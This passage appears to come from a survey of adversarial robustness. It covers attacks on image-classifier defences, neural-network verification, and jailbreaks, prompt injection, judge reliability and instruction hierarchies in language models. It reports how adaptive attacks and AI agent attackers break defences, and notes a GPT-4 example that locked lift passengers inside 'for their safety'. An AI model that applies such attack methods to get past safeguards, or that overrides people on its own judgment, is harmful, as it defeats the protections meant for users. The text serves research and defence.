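| The same, designed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
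| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

Accuracy fell most when the attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial images. Images that fooled the averaging copy usually also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had mostly made errors harder to find. With the better of two attacks for each image, accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large for sampling error to explain.

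The attackers' first report also contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original photograph, so the final changes could be up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected report. Anyone with the altered images can easily check for this kind of error by measuring how far the images are from the originals. Zhang and colleagues now save the images and verify them with a separate program.

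Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 after adding adversarial training. They did not release those models or their training code, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack the models. The human-like perturbations do not make the higher scores more credible, because the version that Zhang and colleagues defeated also produced such perturbations.

### What lasted: adversarial training

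Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as the only exception in a long line of broken defences without proofs. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. The version of Mądry and colleagues from 2017 makes the worst-case loss small instead:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

The attacker's inner problem is to find the change δ within the limit that makes the loss L largest. The defender's outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, the trainer runs projected gradient descent for a few steps on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

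The formula also suggests why adversarial training survives re-evaluation while many additions to it make it worse. The training works only if its attack finds real errors, so a component that hides errors from attacks also keeps the training from removing them. Thermometer encoding weakened the attack, so the network trained on images that were too easy, and its accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Similarly, adding k-Winners-Take-All reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack to almost nothing.

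Adversarial training has improved steadily with larger networks and more data. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% in 2024, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018. The share of test images on which an attack succeeds fell by about half, from 53% to 26%, even though the later network was tested against AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was still about 21 percentage points below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks achieve on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparisons imply that the best earlier defence had a robust accuracy of about 42%.

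Many of these comparisons come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack at fixed perturbation limits. Using the same test for every model stops designers from choosing a weak attack and makes gradual progress visible. The test suits adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are usable. For unusual defences, a good score does not establish robustness, as "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed. AutoAttack's creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

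### Automating the attacker

AutoAdvExBench tests AI agents as attackers. Each agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within a fixed limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The test contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a course, in which known defences were rewritten to be easy to study.

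In the 2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that the combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, at 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%.

The earlier version of the paper shows where agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues divided the job into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defences the best single agent got through:

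| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Agents failed most before any attack began, often because the defence processed images in a complicated way that they could not reproduce. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. Some failures concerned robustness itself. For example, when one agent reached a step with no gradient, it made one up by summing the pixels, which gave it no useful direction.

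These scores therefore measure software skills as well as skill at finding errors. They come from models of 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at programming, so the scores probably understate what automated attackers can do now. A score of 100% is also unlikely, because an adversarially trained network that really keeps more than half of its ordinary accuracy under attack cannot count as broken, however good the attacker is.

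The agents in *Claudini* have the broader task of developing attack algorithms that work on many language models, not just against one defence. If agents can do both jobs cheaply, designers will be able to run a serious adaptive attack before they publish, which could remove the weakest claims.

### Have defences improved?

Carlini (2020) expected to answer yes to the question *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* but could not. Designers were now at least trying to break their own defences. Yet the thirteen defences of 2020 failed in much the same way as those of 2018, even though many of the papers proposing them argued at length that they did not mask gradients.

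Carlini gives three reasons. Evaluating a defence is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Each large conference received fifty to a hundred new defences, too many for the few reviewers who could judge them. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains little by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. Carlini also thinks that reviewers demand high scores against every kind of attacker, which favours exaggerated claims over modest ones that are true.

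In his 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed judging the field by how much it learns rather than how much robustness it gains. By that measure, the broken defences of 2016 to 2018 had some value, because researchers learned from them about gradient masking and the choice of loss functions. Researchers learned much less from Sabre and "Ensemble everything everywhere", because existing techniques were enough to defeat both.

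Adversarial training halved the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 in six years, so it is too strong to say that nothing has improved. The search for new kinds of defence has gone less well, as most ideas have failed and designers have repeated old mistakes. The thirteen defences of 2020 were not a random sample, because the researchers selected them for new ideas. The 2018 study is better evidence of how often defences failed, since it covered every accepted paper of its kind, and seven of the nine defences still failed.

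Adversarial training has improved mainly through larger networks and more data, rather than a new way of making classifiers robust. Its scores are still only upper bounds on robustness, but they are more trustworthy than most because many capable people have tried to lower them.

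## What proofs and certificates settle

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound must come from certificates, which prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same throughout a norm ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate, and no future attack can lower it. Mu and Lim point out that a substantial gap often remains between the two bounds, but for some networks it has almost closed.

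### Searching every case

Many neural networks consist mostly of neurons called ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU is therefore either active, passing on its total unchanged, or inactive. If someone fixes which ones are active, the network becomes a linear function. Linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, can then quickly determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

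Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe an algorithm that avoids most of them:

1. Write down what would break the rule, such as inputs in a certain range and an output above some limit.
2. Give every neuron a value, even if some values exceed their limits or disagree with the ReLU formula.
3. Repair these errors one at a time.
4. If the same ReLU keeps needing repairs, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.
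5. Stop if the values meet every condition, because they describe an input that breaks the rule. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the rule holds.

The algorithm also progressively narrows the range of each neuron's possible totals. A ReLU whose total cannot be negative must be active, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

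### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, by running the network on the input that supposedly breaks the rule, but nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case.

To show that finding such an input is hard, they translate a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find a choice of true and false that meets them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. One ReLU can then test a condition with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

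y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one part is true, and 0 if none is. The network adds the results for all n conditions, and the total reaches n only if every condition holds. One more ReLU per variable can rule out inputs between 0 and 1, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other NP-complete problem.

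This result concerns the worst case. Networks trained for practical tasks can be much easier to verify than networks built from logic puzzles.

### Rules for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

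Each input is a physical quantity, so engineers could write rules about it directly, as they cannot for pixels. Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
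| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Broken by the one network checked |

In the last case, the algorithm produced an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Earlier checks of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, whereas a proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range. But the proofs took a lot of computing. Checking one rule, about slow and distant aircraft, took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and the algorithm ran out of time on four of the 45 networks.

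### Trading precision for speed

Faster verifiers calculate bounds instead of searching through cases. Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum must lie between 0 and 2. In fact the sum never exceeds 1, because the two ReLUs are never active together. A verifier that used only the two separate ranges could not prove that the output stays below 1.5.

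One way to gain precision is to give each neuron an upper bound that varies with x. Here the lines (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2 are upper bounds for the two ReLUs, and they add up to 1. Another way is to split the range of x at zero. On either side only one ReLU is active, so the sum is at most 1. The best current tools use both methods, computing linear bounds on GPUs and splitting a case in two whenever the bounds are too loose to settle it.

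A verifier that relies on limits alone may fail to prove a true claim, but it will not prove a false one as long as its arithmetic is exact. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits cases, proved only 54 of the 139 true claims about the collision-avoidance networks in a recent competition.

### The 2026 verification competition

The earliest verifier that Goodfellow and Papernot describe handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks with up to 138 million parameters. Each task combines a network, a claim about it and a time limit. To solve it, a tool must either prove the claim or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Some of its results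 were as follows:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Three tools solved every collision-avoidance task within the limit of 116 seconds per task. Nine years earlier, some of the same tasks had taken hours.

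Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny by modern standards, yet many of their tasks remained unsolved. For VGG-16, some tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, which makes them much easier than the network's size suggests. The CIFAR-100 and transformer task sets also left out tasks that a simple method could already prove. The winner's overall success rate of 94% therefore does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary photographs.

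The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so AI is reducing the effort needed for verification as well as for attacks.

### The best certified accuracies

Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six networks to the competition and describes them as the state of the art in certified robustness. They come from certified training, which rewards a network for having tight limits so that a verifier can later prove more about it. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

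| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For the CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the verifier left only 134 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The network's robust accuracy on the test set must therefore lie between 35.49% and 36.83%. No attack within that limit can push it below 35.49%, and only those 134 images remain unsettled.

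Certified training makes a network easier to reason about by restricting what it can learn, which also removes much of its accuracy. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same limit, more than the certified network achieves on unaltered photographs. A better attack may lower that figure, but it would have to fall by half to match the certified network's guaranteed accuracy under attack.

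### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier around an ordinary one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

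Moving the original image slightly barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change abruptly. Suppose the ordinary classifier gives the leading label with probability p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner of the vote stays the same for any ℓ2 change smaller than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

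The proof uses the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. With two labels, this classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, so the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image. If the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards the boundary, which is one standard deviation, 1.33 standard deviations remain and about 91% of the copies are still on the correct side. The vote can change only when the image itself reaches the boundary, after a move of 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

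A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.003, which is less than 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An attacker who concentrates the same change on a single value can turn it from black to white.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. If that value is above one half, they issue a certificate, and otherwise they abstain. The guarantee is statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius, so even if all 100,000 agree, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

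The method works with any classifier, however large, which made it the first to give useful certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% for the network used at 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. Each certificate took 110 seconds, while a prediction without one takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But an attacker can look for a change that nearly ties the vote, which makes the classifier abstain even though the theorem holds.

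### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A network that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 should output 1, but on a computer it can output 0. If the label depends on whether the output exceeds one half, a verifier could correctly prove one label under exact arithmetic while the computer returns the other.

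Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that an attacker can exploit this gap systematically. They searched for inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an existing network, and also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. Their search started from synthetic images, whereas *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

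Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when the top two scores nearly tie, but attackers deliberately look for such inputs. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers either model rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Exact methods are slower, however, and Katz and colleagues chose rounded arithmetic for that reason while admitting that it could not guarantee correct results. Researchers are still working on the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about verifying networks as people deploy them, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is about certificates like those of Leino and colleagues, which limit how fast each score can change.

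Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Some false proofs may escape notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, while the winner reported proofs for 123. The designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, so this benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

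### What the formal claim leaves out

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate for a photograph guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within the certified ball. That answer may be wrong, and the certificate does not cover changes outside the ball, such as rotations. Researchers can count the correct certified answers on a test set because they have the labels, but they have no label for a new photograph. Even when an image is labelled, its label may not be right for every image in the ball. For example, the certified MNIST network's answers on altered digits contradicted people's judgement.

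Certified accuracy on a test set is also only an estimate for other photographs. The 35.49% figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point for new photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, but certified accuracy could be much lower on photographs from elsewhere. If the application allows the delay, an operator could instead run the verifier on every new image, though it would not finish within 1,000 seconds for some of them.

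Several of these problems do not arise with the collision-avoidance rules. The rules cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so they need no test set, and they require particular advice rather than just advice that stays the same. But people still had to choose the rules. One rule was that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is slow and far away. Katz and colleagues found inputs that broke this rule in 35 networks. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was distant, and the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.

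A correct proof ends the arms race over the claim it establishes, since no later attack can refute it. But the claim may still be the wrong one to prove. In this case, the verifier correctly reported that 35 networks broke the rule, but the rule itself was wrong.

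## Language models, where neither the attack nor the harm has a formal limit

The engineers who checked the collision-avoidance networks got one rule wrong, but the rule was exact enough for a verifier to test and for people to reconsider. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seldom have a rule that exact. They want a model never to produce "harmful" output, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker can type anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They warn that another decade of research may produce little progress.

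### Two missing limits

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst that an attacker can do to a model f as

δ*(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

C(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of x, and d measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) is usually a norm ball, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Both choices have faults, but a computer can evaluate them.

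Language models have no obvious counterpart to the formal limits on attack and harm used for classifiers. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its output is a text of any length instead of one of ten labels. No simple distance between texts measures harm, because adding the word "not" can reverse what an answer means, and two answers with hardly a word in common can give the same dangerous instructions.

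Attacks on language models have no natural limit on the input. Researchers kept image attackers close to the original photograph so that the right answer would stay the same. But harmful instructions from a language model are unacceptable whatever the question was, and as Rando and colleagues point out, an attacker who wants them has no original input to stay close to. This applies to jailbreaks, where a user tries to get past a model's safeguards. Prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, have no natural limit either.

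Some researchers think this makes the defender's task simpler, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can convey the same knowledge in many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless. A harmful output is also not always a success for the attacker. If the model only repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied, nobody learns anything new.

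Searching for errors is also harder. Text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't make a tiny change and follow the gradient as with pixels. Rando and colleagues report that people still found worse failures than automated methods did. The AI-designed attack algorithms in *Claudini* suggest that this gap is narrowing. But Schwinn and colleagues note that testers lose a useful check, which is whether an attack succeeds when the change has no limit. Automated attacks on language models often fail even then, so a tester can't tell whether the model is safe or the attack is weak.

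### When another model decides what counts as harm

Early tests of language models checked answers for set phrases, such as refusals. Most researchers now ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because the judge's output takes the place of the missing definition of harm. This method can also unfairly favour defences that filter answers with a model similar to the judge, because the filter will block the answers that the judge would have flagged and miss the ones that the judge misses.

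An attack on an image classifier gives a valid upper bound on its robustness. This no longer holds when a fallible judge decides whether a language model's answer is harmful, because the judge may count a failed attack as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models and used one judge to flag harmful answers. People read 6,642 of the flagged answers and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The researchers also tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this collection, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of their scores were close to that. On plain requests with no attack, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model's answers and 58% for another's.

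These figures understate the judges' general accuracy because the collection leaves out answers that the first judge passed as safe, most of which were refusals or irrelevant. The four judges also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the flagged answers determine an attack's reported success rate, so mistakes on them matter most.

A judge's false alarms matter especially when an attack makes many attempts, since researchers usually count one flagged answer as a success. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99.9%, so the attack will almost certainly be counted as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

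Using several judges does not solve the problem, because on some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Keeping the 41 topics that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to only 70%. This selection also narrows the test to harms that are easy to recognise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at spotting explicit content, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

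Even the human ratings depend on how harm is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Rating real danger instead would require experts because, as Rando and colleagues note, most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

### Smaller problems with exact answers

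Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. independently reached similar diagnoses and largely agree on the remedy. Both want researchers to work on smaller problems where success has an exact definition, as it does when perturbations are confined to a norm ball.

For example, Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing a single, easily recognised harm, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, instead of mixing toxicity, copyright and dangerous knowledge in one score. A program can detect slurs without a judge. A ban on all slurs would be too strict as a policy, because a model behaving correctly may have to quote a slur to explain what it means, but it would be adequate for comparing defences.

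Another example is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The designers know that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one has failed. This restores a check that language models otherwise lack. But this check measures the quality of attacks and provides little evidence about whether a chatbot is safe.

They also want researchers to use open models and shared leaderboards, because companies change their commercial models without notice, and nobody can repeat the earlier experiments. Rando and colleagues put more weight on a paper's purpose. They argue that a paper exposing a danger in a real product can be valuable even without a precise measure of harm, but that a paper meant to advance scientific understanding should address a formal problem. Authors should say which of the two they are attempting.

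Both remedies have drawbacks. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple problems may widen the gap between research and real attacks, which have to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model. People found some of the most effective ways around safeguards by studying real models, and a simplified test would have missed them. Open models may also lag behind commercial ones, so researchers could spend years on weaknesses that companies have already fixed. Rando and colleagues admit that a precisely defined problem can stay unsolved, as robustness in a norm ball has. They still prefer such problems because they see little hope for vague ones if researchers can't make progress on precise ones.

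Schwinn and colleagues also doubted that outsiders would keep re-testing published defences, because large models are expensive to run. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks overcame 12 published defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them.

### Written rules as a policy

Developers do write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a long document called the Model Spec and explains its design in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec contains rules that no user can override, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm, and defaults that users can change, such as tone. For grey areas, it lists considerations to weigh and gives examples of good and bad answers.

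In Lampson's terms this is a policy, and a much more informative one than "be helpful and safe". But OpenAI compares it to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings, and doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters. OpenAI also keeps changing the text. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises.

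A security policy should let people agree on whether a given act breaks it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec meets this standard. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values. Three leading models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then read the whole document and judged whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with it.

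One evaluator found fault with 48.1% of the answers, and the other two with 35.5% and 36.5%. On average, two evaluators agreed about 72% of the time. Some of that is luck. If each had flagged 40% of the answers at random, they would have agreed on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one that contained no false statements. One evaluator accepted it, but another thought that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy.

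Some rules also contradict each other. Under one rule, the model is supposed to assume that users mean well, while others restrict risky information. If a request has both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, answering may break the restrictions, and refusing may break the rule about assuming good intent. The five OpenAI models all broke the rules in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so ordinary conversations should cause fewer conflicts, but attackers can look for difficult cases.

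Courts have long had to apply vague rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) lists some of the ways they cope, such as following precedent, hearing appeals and striking down laws that are too vague. Training a model on written principles usually involves nothing similar. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When GPT-4 was told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, it shut two passengers inside for their own safety.

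He and colleagues tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules and gave interpreters instructions on how to read them. Both remedies made a panel's judgments significantly more consistent. Consistent judgments make a policy easier to enforce, but they can still be wrong, as the near-unanimous judgments of harm were.

### An exact rule about whose instructions count

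One part of the Model Spec is precise enough to write as a formula. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI first, then the developer of an app, then the user, and last any text that the model reads through a tool, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define what should happen when instructions conflict. Start with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that the i-th source would accept. Then, working down the ranking,

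Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose an app's developer bans a certain word. If the user asks for a short answer, the model should follow both instructions by giving a short answer without that word. If the user demands the banned word, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the user's demand.

The formula still needs instructions with clear meanings. Guo and colleagues therefore trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini only on rules that a short program can check, such as avoiding a word or keeping a number secret. They left out jailbreaks because they considered them too ambiguous. Another model generated new attacks throughout training, much as in adversarial training for images. Training also included harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

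They then paid 127 people to attack the models. An attacker working on one task succeeded against the original model 36.2% of the time. The success rate against the trained model was 11.7%, even though people made more attempts, about 52 per task instead of 33. Adding a second model to check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%.

This is a clear improvement, but an average hides the worst case. About 17 people attacked most of the tasks. If each had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. (Some tasks are harder than others, so the true figure is probably lower.)

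The training also helped with requests that no program can grade. When the model had a written safety policy in its instructions, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained as helpful as before. Its ordinary chat got slightly worse, with its win rate in comparisons with an older model falling from 71% to 66%. This transfer supports the case for small, exact problems, whereas robustness within the norm ball mostly failed to extend to other kinds of change. But the formula only determines whose instructions take priority, so a model that follows the ranking perfectly still has to interpret the top instruction if it is vague.

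### More time to reason

A model can also become more robust without new training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, different amounts of time to reason before answering. They compare the written rules to the law and the model to a judge. They wanted to test only the judge, so they needed tasks where the law was clear.

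In one such task, the model had to solve a mathematical problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The problem has one right answer, so anyone can tell whether the attack worked. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word.

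When an automated attacker requested harmful help, more reasoning by the model made little difference, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often found wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules, but the grading program still counted the answer as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to this mismatch, not to a lack of robustness. Either explanation is possible, because human raters often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful.

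Forty people also attacked o1-preview, trying to get content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as help with illegal acts. They didn't know how much reasoning the model was using.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

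Reasoning can therefore help with realistic policies too. Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, and the middle three levels hardly differ. However, at most settings, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

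Altered photographs are an exception, because a clear goal was not enough for extra reasoning to help much. Naming the object in a photograph is a fairly clear task, yet McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning only reduced the attack's success rate from 46% to 39%.

### When an explicit instruction helps

McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can't apply a rule to an input it has already misread. They tested three models that accept both images and text and differ mainly in how much adversarial training they had received. Each model had to describe a picture containing a written message that the attacker wanted the model to repeat. The attacker could also change every pixel value by up to 16/255. In half the tests, the prompt included an instruction not to let text in the picture influence the answer.

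The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to produce the attacker's message.

| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Light | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

All three models received the same clear instruction, but it helped only the most robust one. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the untrained model's result varied a lot between them. A second experiment, with 12 combinations of image and question, had a similar result. The attacker could now change pixels by up to 64/255, and the researchers repeated the security instruction up to five times. This raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained model.

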